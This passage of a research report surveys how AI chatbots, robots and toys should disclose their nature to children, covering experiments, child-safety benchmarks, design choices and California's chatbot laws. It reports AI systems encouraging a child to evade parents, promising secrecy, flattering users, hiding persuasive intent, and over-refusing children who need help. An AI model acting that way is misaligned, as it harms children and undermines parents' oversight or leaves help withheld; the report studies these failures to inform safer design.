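| Robot seems similar to the child | Lower (1.2) | Lower after the self-description | Lower |
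| Trust | Lower (0.6) | No reliable change | Lower |
| Closeness | No reliable change (0.2 lower) | No reliable change | Lower |

The largest effects in the 2020 column partly measure whether the children had listened, because they rated the statement "Nao can think for itself" after hearing that the robot can't. The explanations had much less effect on their answers to a more general question. On a nine-point scale from human to machine, children who had heard the fourteen explanations placed Nao at 6.00 on average, just past the middle, and the others placed it at 5.03.

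Children's trust in the robot, Nao, fell from 4.33 to 3.89 out of 5, which is still high. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the children may have felt that the robot was hiding what the experimenter told them. That can't be the whole explanation, because trust also fell in the 2023 study, where the robot gave the information itself. This loss of trust gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such disclosures.

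### Why closeness fell only once

Part of the disagreement may be chance, because both results are compatible with a single modest effect. In the 2020 study, the two groups differed in closeness by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but with 72 children in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a rise of 0.10 to a fall of 0.38. If such disclosures really lower closeness by 0.3 standard deviations, a study of that size would detect the effect about four times in ten, and one the size of the 2023 study about seven times in ten.

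Who tells the children may also matter. The team had an adult speak in the 2020 experiment because children find adults more credible than robots, and because a robot that lists its own shortcomings seems self-aware. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to animals, television characters and imaginary companions, so learning from an adult what Nao lacks need not stop them from feeling close to it. Hearing the same facts from the robot may feel more like rejection. According to *Transparent robots*, the children felt less close to the robot partly because it seemed less human and less like themselves.

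But a robot's talk about itself doesn't always have this effect. In *The wizard and I*, the robot's self-description changed neither trust nor closeness. Revealing the operator didn't change them either, though it made the robot seem less independent and less human. One possible reason is that children who knew a woman across the room was choosing Nao's lines decided they were really talking with her and saw no reason for mistrust. Each comparison also had only about 84 children on each side.

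The content of the disclosure probably matters most. Van Straten and colleagues describe three earlier studies in which children learned about a robot's machinery, saw someone program it or heard an adult introduce it as a machine. None of this clearly changed how the children saw the robot. These disclosures told children that the robot was a machine, but children can easily believe that a machine has a mind. The 2020 explanations challenged that belief directly.

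A similar script would be harder to write for a language model. The experimenter had the children answer "pizza" when Nao's program expected fries or pancakes, and Nao couldn't respond properly, whereas a chatbot could discuss pizza. The experimenter also said that a robot can only say what people have put into its computer beforehand, which isn't true of a chatbot. An adult could still say that the chatbot has no human feelings, but a child can't test that, and a warm persona will keep making it seem false.

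### Testing the case for labels

The case for a label assumes that a child notices it, understands it, remembers it and then behaves differently. Most recent evidence on these steps comes from adults.

Adults notice AI labels. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults, some of whom saw an "AI-generated" card before a chat and a banner during it. Afterwards, 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it, but 29.5% of those who saw no label also remembered one, so recall is an unreliable sign of having noticed. People also learned little from the label, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked with a chatbot. Written labels don't help children who can't yet read.

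There is less evidence that children understand labels. Jayathilake and Ma describe a proposal by Hong and colleagues that users, particularly children, first treat an AI as a social partner, then grasp what it is for, and only later reason about how it works. An AI's strange mistakes are supposed to push users from one stage to the next. This is a theory, but if it is right, watching a character fail may teach a child more than a label does. An experimenter introduced Sagi and Reut as AI to the children who chatted with them. One girl said she had known throughout that it was a simulation, and Elbaum and colleagues think this may be why she found the two not especially real. Most of the others found the characters realistic despite the same introduction.

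Children can remember a spoken disclosure for at least a few minutes. In the 2020 Amsterdam experiment, children rated how strongly they agreed that the experimenter had told them the facts about robots. Those who had heard the facts averaged 4.68 out of 5, and those who had not averaged 2.25. The researchers did not ask them again a week later. A child also needs to recall the disclosure at the right moment, such as when a character says it is lonely, and a memory test with an interviewer doesn't measure that.

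In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label did not make a chatbot less persuasive. The chatbot argued for a policy, and support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw one. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to persuade them and hide that it was doing so. Showing the instructions was an operator disclosure, since it told people what the campaign behind the chatbot wanted.

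Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested warnings about chatbots in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a general warning that people can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. Such warnings cut the chatbot's effect on political attitudes by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection.

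Warnings did much less to counter flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 adults discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they were still about as sure that they had been right and no more willing to make up with the other person. The margins of error do not rule out a small benefit, up to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

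Two things might explain why a warning works against an AI that campaigns but fails against one that flatters. First, flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that none of their labels reduced those feelings. Second, the direction of the pressure could matter. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against what people already believed, so the warning gave them a reason to keep their beliefs. Someone who has just been told that a quarrel was somebody else's fault has to give up a comfortable belief to benefit from a warning. But in the British experiment, the disclosure helped people about equally whether or not they had favored the policy beforehand, which counts against this second explanation.

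Either way, an AI peer that praises a child and takes her side after a fight with a friend is much closer to the flattering chatbot. Adults who could read the warning trusted that chatbot a little less, but its view of their quarrel still influenced them. 10-year-olds would probably not resist that influence any better.

Teaching children about AI may achieve more than labeling it, but the results are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites an earlier, short lesson that did not stop students from relying too much on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

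### Do reminders hurt the children they are for?

New York and California now require companion chatbots to repeat during long use that they are AI. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders could fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning.

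One argument against reminders is that people who grow attached to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human, so they learn nothing from a reminder. That knowledge may even be part of the attraction. A teenager can tell a chatbot something embarrassing because it won't tease them or turn the school against them. Since confiding tends to strengthen attachment, a reminder that no human is listening could lead the teenager to confide more and grow more attached.

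The researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is artificial, and a reminder brings that sadness back. An isolated user may feel more alone on reading that their only source of support isn't a person. In the worst case, the researchers fear that reminding users they can't be with the companion in this world could contribute to suicidal thoughts about joining it. One young person who died had expressed that wish in their last message. In an interview reported in Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026), Campos-Castillo cautions that outside stress and poor mental health may have driven such cases.

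The first step of this argument is sound for adults and probably for most teenagers, but there is some experimental evidence against the second. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German university students exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner. People or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance, and the researchers varied whether students believed the partner was human or AI. Those who believed it was AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close (3.72 against 4.17 on a nine-point scale). But in conversations that students believed were with a person, those who revealed more about themselves didn't feel reliably closer to their partner.

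The label therefore slightly reduced attachment but didn't prevent it, since closeness still rose by about one point during the AI-labeled conversations. But these were single conversations of about 15 minutes between strangers, and the team excluded people with mental health difficulties, the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

No experiment has tested the claim that reminding users they are talking to an AI can worsen distress. The claim rests on interviews, plausible reasoning and a very small number of deaths, and it would be unethical to test the most serious version by sending reminders to suicidal teenagers. Researchers could still compare how lonely ordinary users feel after a reminder during small talk and after one that interrupts a confession.

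This argument may not apply to young children. A 5-year-old may not know what is talking to her, so an identity disclosure can tell her something new. Şahin suggests child-friendly disclaimers, repeated "on a reasonable basis", while acknowledging the paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. A capacity disclosure can also tell older children something new, since they may know that a character is software and still believe that it cares about them. The 2023 Amsterdam result suggests that such a disclosure can weaken attachment, and in the study of two transcripts, adolescents felt less close to the version that said AI has no feelings. A capacity disclosure is also the kind most likely to hurt a lonely child.

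Others defend disclosure as a matter of honesty. According to the University of Amsterdam (2021), some ethicists want people to be entirely open with children about what robots are and can do. If children have a right not to be misled, disclosure is worthwhile even when it doesn't change their attachment. This is a good reason to tell every child clearly once and answer truthfully afterward, but a weaker reason to repeat the message every few hours to a child who already knows.

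Not reminding a lonely user that they are talking to an AI can also do harm. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults in which chatbot conversations seemed to leave people lonelier. If that holds for teenagers, sparing an isolated 15-year-old the reminder preserves a comfort that may be making them lonelier.

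Different wording could reduce the conflict. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* applies power-dependence theory, which holds that people depend more on a source of companionship when they have fewer alternatives. "I am not human" takes something away from an isolated child without adding alternatives. A message that also helps the child reach a cousin, a counselor or a friend might add one. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders, but they want research on when to send them and when to hold them back.

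The interval between reminders determines which children see one. The typical young user in the American monitoring data spent only seconds a day on AI apps. A reminder after every three hours of chatting would miss almost all of these children and reach only the heaviest users, including those it could upset.

### When one child adds an AI and another joins later

In all of these experiments, one person was told about one machine. No published study appears to test disclosure in a children's group chat, so the comparison below is analysis.

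Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi, all 12, share a group chat. On Monday Ana adds Robin, an AI character that jokes like a classmate. On Thursday their friend Dev joins. The app has at least four ways to tell the children that Robin is an AI.

| Method | Ben and Chidi | Dev | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single notice when Ana adds Robin | See it if they open the chat in time | Probably never sees it | New messages push it out of view |
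| Permanent label beside Robin's name | See it with every message | Sees it with Robin's first message | Requires reading, and children may stop noticing it |
| Distinct voice, in a spoken chat | Hear it whenever Robin talks | Hears it at once | Children must learn what the voice means |
| Truthful answer when someone asks | Learn only if somebody asks | Learns only if somebody asks | A child with no suspicion won't ask |

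A single notice is less likely to reach every child as the group grows. If each child has a 90% chance of seeing it, independently of the others, there is a 73% chance that all three of Robin's companions on Monday will know, even if we treat Ana like the others. In a class chat with 24 children, that chance falls to 8%. The app could post the notice again whenever somebody joins, which would help Dev but not a child who missed it the first time.

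Children will also tell each other who is an AI. Ben can warn Dev that Robin is a bot, and that may be the most effective disclosure because it comes from a friend, in words Dev understands. But Ben may instead tell Dev, as a joke, that Robin goes to another school. A label on each message would show Dev the truth, and it would still be visible in a screenshot that a child forwards to someone outside the group.

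A distinct voice suits games and toys, where children are looking elsewhere or can't yet read. But a voice that marks Robin as a machine might also lower its standing in the group, as with Phoenix's accents. In a game where players can disguise their own voices, a metallic sound doesn't prove that the speaker is a machine.

Having Robin say it is an AI when asked is useful mainly as a backup. Dev may not ask in front of everyone for fear of looking foolish, but once anybody asks, the whole group hears the answer while they are curious. Robin has to say it is an AI even if that breaks its persona, and it should give the same answer if Dev asks in private.

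Dev can learn from any of the four methods that Robin is an AI and still not know what matters most to him. He doesn't know whether Robin reads every message or only those that mention it, whether it has stored what the others wrote before Thursday, or which company receives his messages. Ana may have seen a screen about this when she added Robin. If she leaves the chat and Robin stays, nobody still in the chat will have seen that screen.

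## Designing AI behavior for children of different ages

Even with a label, Robin could flatter Dev, promise to keep his secrets and message him at bedtime. Its developers control this behavior through the character's written instructions, the model's training and the app, which stores memories and sends notifications. Testers increasingly use software that simulates a child to check how a design behaves before many children use it.

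### How child-safety tests work

The simplest tests send a model one message and grade the reply. In 2025, *MinorBench* tested six models this way to see whether they refused unsuitable requests from children. It drew on what students had asked a chatbot at a middle school. But refusal is often the wrong goal, since a 9-year-old who asks how babies are made needs a short, true answer.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) sent 500 messages to seven models. In four of the twelve risk categories, the sender is a child, such as one attached to a chatbot. In the other eight, the sender wants to use AI against children. Three language models graded each reply from 1 (safe) to 5, and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counted as a failure.

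One grader, Claude Opus 4.6, carried 70% of the weight, so a 2 from Opus failed a reply even if the other two graders gave it a 1. Opus was also one of the models tested, as was Claude Fable 5 from the same company, and both did well. But the researchers chose the weights to match human judgments, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. A bigger limitation is that a program that refused every message would have passed 99.9% of the time. The test can't measure how refusals harm a child who needs help.

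Longer tests use a second language model to play the child. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) had one model play a child aged 7 to 11 and ask five questions, each following up on the last answer. Another model graded every answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support. Several models, mostly smaller ones, got worse as the conversation continued, mainly because they refused more and became less supportive rather than because they gave more harmful content.

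The testing project KORA uses the same method. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports its results for the models themselves. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* covers 11 finished apps, which the simulated child used through their ordinary interfaces. KORA also checked 22 features of each app, such as its sign-up process and privacy policy. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers.

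| Test | Who the "child" was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, June 2026 | Single messages from children or from people targeting them | Failures ranged from 2.3% (Claude Fable 5) to 58.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| Arif and colleagues, 2026 | A simulated child aged 7–11 | Best single-message score with the age stated: 4.98 out of 5 (Qwen-3.6-27B) |
| Herlin, 2026 | Simulated children of several ages | Median scores: Anthropic's models 75%, OpenAI's 55%, Mistral's 13% |
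| KORA, July 2026 | Simulated children aged 10–12 and 13–17 | 47% of 1,144 conversations failed |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | Testers with teenagers' accounts | ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals it should have made |

The tests can rank the same model differently. GPT-5.4 came last in CAREBench but near the top of Herlin's ranking for online safety. A likely reason is that most of CAREBench's categories simulate people who target children, while Herlin's scenarios simulate the child.

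Models scored much higher when the prompt indicated that the user was a child. Stating the child's age raised scores in Herlin's test by 26 points on average, and all 32 models improved. In the single-message part of Arif and colleagues' test, models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing suggested the user was a child, and every model scored above 3.8 when its instructions gave the age. Many models can therefore already adapt to children, but an app has to indicate when the user is a child. ChatGPT is supposed to estimate a user's age and switch teenagers to the safer version, but it never switched the Youth AI Safety Institute's accounts registered to adults, even after testers said they were 13.

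### What simulated children miss

Simulated children speak in full sentences more often than real children do. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared conversations written by GPT-4 with transcripts of real ones. Fragments without a verb, such as "the big one", made up between 31% and 46% of utterances in the real conversations, but less than 5% in those GPT-4 wrote for ages 5 and up. Real speakers also strayed further than simulated ones from what the other person had just said.

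GPT-4 is an old model, and children may type more tidily than they talk. But *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) also found that model-written text meant to sound like a child's differed from real children's writing in vocabulary, sentence length and meaning. Human raters judged 70% of the questions from Arif and colleagues' simulated child clearly childlike and another 26% childlike with minor problems. A model could pass a test in which a simulated child says "I feel sad and want to hurt myself" and still fail to notice when a real 8-year-old expresses the same feeling in half a sentence between two remarks about a game.

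Preschoolers are especially hard to simulate, and few tests simulate them. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, simulated children at four stages of development and found that models did up to 11.5% worse with the youngest than with a standard user. Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* provides 2,312 prompts in 23 languages and a companion app for ages 4 to 8.

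The simulated child also has no history with the character, and KORA acknowledges that its short conversations miss a bond that builds over weeks. Each of these tests simulates a single user, so none covers what happens when a friend is reading over the child's shoulder.

### Persona, memory and praise

When an AI claims to have feelings, a child may grow attached to it under a false belief or feel responsible for its happiness. In one of Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' prompts, a child's parents have taken away the phone because of a chatbot friend. The model Kimi K2 Thinking told the child they could still reach it from a library computer and that it would be waiting. The experiments with robots and transcripts suggest that a plainer persona makes children feel less close to a machine.

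In Herlin's results, how well a model avoided acting human explained only about 1% of the differences in overall safety. This may not mean that persona hardly matters, because the safety score covers 25 risks, including cheating and bias, and most of them have little to do with friendship.

A ban on all pretend feelings would also rule out useful fiction. In Lilo, children can't practice responding to a hurt friend unless Reut can act hurt. In one study that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, chatbots that described their own worries encouraged teenagers to talk about theirs. A narrower rule would let a character show feelings toward other characters, but never toward the child. Romance needs a stricter rule for teenagers. The review found that children of all ages treated chatbots as friends, but only adolescents treated them as romantic partners, though that finding comes from a single study.

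Memory makes an AI character harder for a child to give up and leaves a record that others may read, as the sale of Character.AI showed. No study of children has isolated how much memory adds to attachment. But without memory, a tutor would forget which fractions a child finds hard, and a chatbot would forget that a teenager mentioned suicide last week. Developers could store schoolwork by default, keep what a child says about feelings and family quarrels only briefly, and let the child see and delete both. Records of warning signs need separate treatment because a child in danger may delete them.

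Praise is harmful when it turns into sycophancy. In KORA's test, whether an app resisted flattering the child predicted its safety better than any other behavior measured. This is a correlation across only 11 apps, and the makers of the less flattering ones may have been careful in other ways too. But the experiment with flattering chatbots also suggests that the flattery itself has to change, because warning adults about it did little to reduce its influence.

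Some children need encouragement to speak at all, so an AI character that never praises them would be a poor partner. A character can praise a child for trying a second method without agreeing that a quarrel was all another child's fault.

### Questions, notifications and session length

Questions like "How did that make you feel?" invite a child to confide. The Amsterdam experiment showed that even bland questions can raise children's trust in a robot that has done nothing to earn it. But a child's answer may also show that the child is in trouble. A character could therefore ask about feelings when the child has raised them or seems to be in danger, and use the answer to help the child find a person who can help. It shouldn't ask just to keep the conversation going.

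There is little evidence that any child benefits from a notification saying that a character misses them. Reminders about a quiz or a planned practice session are more useful, and the app can send them in its own name rather than the character's, at hours the family has chosen.

Limits on session length protect sleep and leave time for other people. One app in KORA's test played along when a simulated teenager skipped sports practice to keep talking to it. Limits also reduce the risk that safeguards will weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI has admitted they can. But a fixed cutoff could end the conversation just as a child begins to describe abuse. Before closing, the app should check for danger and, if it finds any, show the child how to reach a person.

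OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders and Quiet Hours, which parents can set. Neither the announcement nor the test shows whether teenagers stop when they see a break reminder.

### Secrets and referral to adults

Adults who groom children often ask them to keep secrets, and a character that does the same teaches the child to accept such requests. In KORA's test, a Character.AI chatbot told a simulated lonely 10-year-old that it would never leave and added, "Secret's safe with me." The company had banned such chats for minors months earlier. A character also can't honestly promise secrecy while a company stores the conversation.

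OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) treats requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior as a reason for extra care. That leaves room for ordinary privacy. A 15-year-old who is unsure about their sexuality and has hostile parents may need somewhere to ask questions. The AI can refuse to promise secrecy and tell the teenager who might see the chat, without reporting everything they say.

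Referral to adults had the strongest link to safety in Herlin's comparison. How often a model suggested a parent, teacher or other trusted adult accounted for 77% of the variation in overall scores. Part of this link probably comes from the scoring, since a grader is likely to count a referral as part of a safe answer.

It also matters which adult the AI suggests. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. Sixteen sent the child to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 20 clearly named someone outside the situation. Training can help. A model the researchers adapted for children named a fallback, such as a teacher or school nurse, in all 16 replies they checked, while the original model did so in none. The contact also has to work. According to KORA, Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia a hotline number that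 had been disconnected since 2023.

A child who has nobody else may stop asking for help if every answer is "talk to a trusted adult". In the same test by Arif and colleagues, when the models had no sign that a child was asking, 84% of their replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. A better reply asks about immediate danger, then suggests two people the child could talk to and helps the child write the first sentence to one of them.

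### How often to speak in a group

An AI that answers every message can leave children less room to talk and end up settling their arguments for them. No published study appears to compare different amounts of AI talk in a group of children, so designers have no tested figure for how much the AI should say. It should probably say less than an equal share, because the children need the practice at conversation.

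A cautious default would be for the AI to speak only when someone addresses it, wait longer for young children than feels natural, and let any child quiet it, which the children at the mathematics camp also wanted. It should still be able to interrupt for a safety problem. The drawback is that quiet children might never address it. In Peers4U, private questions from a virtual classmate drew far more replies than questions to the whole group, but they also create a one-to-one relationship that the other children can't see. An AI could send a shy child a private prompt about the task, then suggest sharing the answer with the group.

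### Whether an AI may act as a friend

OpenAI wrote its under-18 principles for ages 13 to 17 in December 2025 and made them stricter the following August. It now instructs ChatGPT to avoid romantic talk, not to make teenagers emotionally reliant on it, and never to hint that it is conscious or can feel. The wording quoted by the Youth AI Safety Institute also bars ChatGPT from suggesting that it has a physical presence or personal feelings for a young user. The institute's testers found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it like a person, so the written rule didn't reliably control the product.

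OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganizes the company's general rules around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part on using memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

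Doing what a child wants can conflict with protecting that child. A lonely 14-year-old may sincerely want a chatbot to act as a girlfriend, and a good memory would help the chatbot understand that wish. OpenAI's rules settle the conflict by letting users direct the model only within limits the company sets.

Other developers have restricted access instead of writing a detailed rule about friendship. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, and Meta suspended its characters for teenagers. In 2024 Anthropic kept its Claude app adults-only but began letting other companies build products for minors on its models if they added safeguards. OpenAI has worked with Common Sense Media and the organization everyone.ai on teen safety policies that outside developers can adopt. Such policies might have helped the maker of the Kumma teddy bear.

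In the third version of its guidance on AI and children, published in December 2025, UNICEF asks governments and companies to protect children's safety and privacy and support their development. The American Psychological Association, in a June 2025 health advisory, calls for adolescents to have healthy boundaries with simulated human relationships. Nomisha Kurian's 2024 child-safety framework has 28 questions, such as whether a chatbot understands how children speak and whether it encourages them to turn to a responsible adult. Kurian warns of an "empathy gap", in which a chatbot sounds caring but fails to respond to what a child needs.

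A company could satisfy much of this guidance with a warm character that has limits. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a Common Sense Media fact sheet supporting a New York bill, goes further by backing a ban on features that simulate companionship for minors, including through personification, emotional engagement and the retention of user data. If read broadly, the ban could rule out Sagi and Reut, or a tutor with a name and a memory.

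The evidence supports banning AI companions from claiming affection, promising never to leave or trying to keep a child away from other people, but it is weaker for banning every friendly persona. The short studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed can show that children enjoyed a companion and learned from it, but not how a year with one would affect them. There is so little research on chatbots and children under 6 that toy makers have little basis for calling an artificial friend safe for that age group.

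### Parental controls and a teenager's privacy

A parent who plays with a 5-year-old and a talking toy can correct the toy's false claims immediately. The study with Fluffo suggested that playing together also changes the activity. But playing together takes time, and a family may have bought the toy to keep the child busy while a parent makes dinner.

ChatGPT's parental controls let a parent with a linked account set Quiet Hours, manage some settings and receive alerts about serious danger. Elgan (2026) notes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the alerts contain limited information and that parents can't read the conversations. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, but the institute received no alerts. It received them only on accounts with weeks of sensitive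 conversations. A parent who relies on the alerts could easily assume that a child is safe because none has arrived.

More sensitive alerts would produce more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 teenagers are in serious danger, and a system detects nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will send about 29 alerts, about 20 of them false. A false alarm may start a useful conversation, or it may expose a private worry and lead the teenager to use an account their parents don't know about. Even a correct alert could make things worse if a parent is the source of the danger.

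The right amount of parental oversight changes with age. A parent can reasonably hear everything a 5-year-old says to a toy. With a 10-year-old, a parent might see the topics and time spent, with the child's knowledge, and sometimes look through a chat with the child. At 15, alerts for serious danger are easier to justify than full transcripts, provided the teenager knows in advance what will trigger an alert and can choose a trusted adult other than a parent to receive it.

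If Ana's mother can read everything Robin receives in a group chat, she can also read what Ben and Chidi wrote. Settings on Ana's account can protect Ana, but they shouldn't give her mother access to other children's messages.

### Answering "Are you my friend?"

The three replies below apply this evidence to a talking toy, a game character and a general chatbot. Nobody has tested these exact words.

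| Age | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| 5 | "I'm a talking toy. I don't get happy or sad, so I'm not a friend like a person is. We can still play! Who can we show your tower to?" |
| 10 | "Not the way a classmate is. I'm a computer program, so I can't care about you or miss you. I can play this game with you, or help you plan what to say to a friend." |
| 15 | "No. I'm an AI, and I don't have feelings about you. You can still think things through with me. Is there someone you'd feel okay texting about this too?" |

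The reply to the 5-year-old uses the word "toy" because a phrase like "AI language model" probably means nothing at that age. The sentence about feelings matters more, since children of 5 and 6 attributed many feelings to Fluffo. At this age "friend" often means someone who is fun to play with, so the reply accepts the game and brings in another person. If the child has clearly said "let's pretend", the toy can play a friend in the story. If it is unclear whether the child is pretending, a truthful answer is safer.

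A 10-year-old can understand a longer explanation of what the program lacks. The explanation may reduce the child's trust in the character, as in the 2023 Amsterdam experiment, but that is acceptable because a friendly manner is not evidence that the character's facts are right. The reply offers practice that could help with a real friend, but doesn't ask how the child feels because the child hasn't raised a problem.

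The 15-year-old almost certainly knows that the chatbot is an AI and may really be asking whether anyone cares. Just reminding them that it is an AI could hurt, so the reply keeps the conversation open and points them toward a person. It leaves out "I'm always here", which adolescents in the transcript study found appealing, because no company can guarantee it. If the answer is "nobody", the chatbot should suggest a particular kind of person, such as a school counselor, without assuming that home is safe. If the teenager mentions suicide, the chatbot should offer crisis help before discussing friendship. In a group chat, it should leave out the question about texting someone, because a 15-year-old may not want to answer it in front of friends.

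## What American laws require

From January 2027, a chatbot operator in New York could have to pay up to $25,000 if its chatbot answers yes when a user under 18 asks, "Are you my friend?" Congress has passed no comparable law, so requirements vary by state. California and New York have gone furthest. California requires companies to assess risks to children, change default settings and pay for outside audits, while New York bans twelve features.

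### California's first law, and a veto

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in an adaptive, human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker calls it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, names ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose products that can qualify.

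Under SB 243, whoever makes a chatbot available (the operator) must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. The law doesn't specify whether that person is an adult or a 6-year-old. Every operator must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services.

When operators know a user is a minor, they must also tell the minor that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours, they must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

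According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to the bill replaced outside audits with self-reporting, exempted smart speakers and some video game characters, and dropped the three-hour reminder for users not known to be minors. Some backers then withdrew their support.

A stricter bill, AB 1064, reached Newsom the same year. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things. Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could amount to a total ban on minors using these chatbots. His worry was reasonable, because almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough, and a company can't easily prove that its model never will.

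Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on children's chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's loopholes and to OpenAI helping to write its own rules. The two organizations halted the measure, and legislators based a new bill on the same framework.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed that bill, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that a company that excludes minors need only check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Character.AI, which closed open-ended chat to minors, could comply this way.

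Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks of physical and financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must document its tests and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. This requirement is useful because those benchmarks rely mostly on simulated children who have no history with the chatbot.

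Only a parent can change the default settings, and if no parent has linked an account, they stay as they are:

- Persistent memory is off. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may turn it on by default if it has effective controls against memory weakening its safety measures.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session can last up to one hour, and a child can spend two hours a day in total on the operator's companion chatbots.

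The law's definition of memory excludes information the company needs to keep a child safe or to apply the user's preferences, so a chatbot could still take account of a suicidal message from last week.

The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from manipulating children. The chatbot may not claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, so Mina's plush fox could no longer tell her that it is sad. SB 243 exempts some stand-alone voice assistants, but not one that sustains a relationship, as the fox does. The chatbot may not express romantic interest in a child, claim to understand the child through a special relationship, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or praise the child more than the context warrants. It also may not discourage breaks or help a child hide their use of it from parents. The text doesn't forbid a name, a personality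 or a friendly manner. A California teachers' union had asked for a ban on simulated friendship, but the legislature didn't adopt one.

If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. Companies may not sell personal information the chatbot collects from children, or use what a child says in a chat to target advertising. They may still show labeled advertisements that fit the current session.

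An outside auditor will check compliance every two years. The public will see only a high-level summary, but the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. A separate law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register with the state and sets standards for their independence. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

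| Date | What changes in California |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 243's three duties toward known minors end; operators must determine ages or protect everyone |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, new AI notices and bans on manipulation begin |
| January 1, 2028 | The attorney general must have a public system for complaints about chatbots |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits of existing chatbots are due |
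| January 1, 2032 | Audits extend to operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue |

Adam's Law deletes the AI notice for known minors and the three-hour reminder, and nothing in the text delays that deletion. The replacement notice starts six months later. On a plain reading, from January to June 2027 California will specifically require a chatbot to tell a 12-year-old it is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled.

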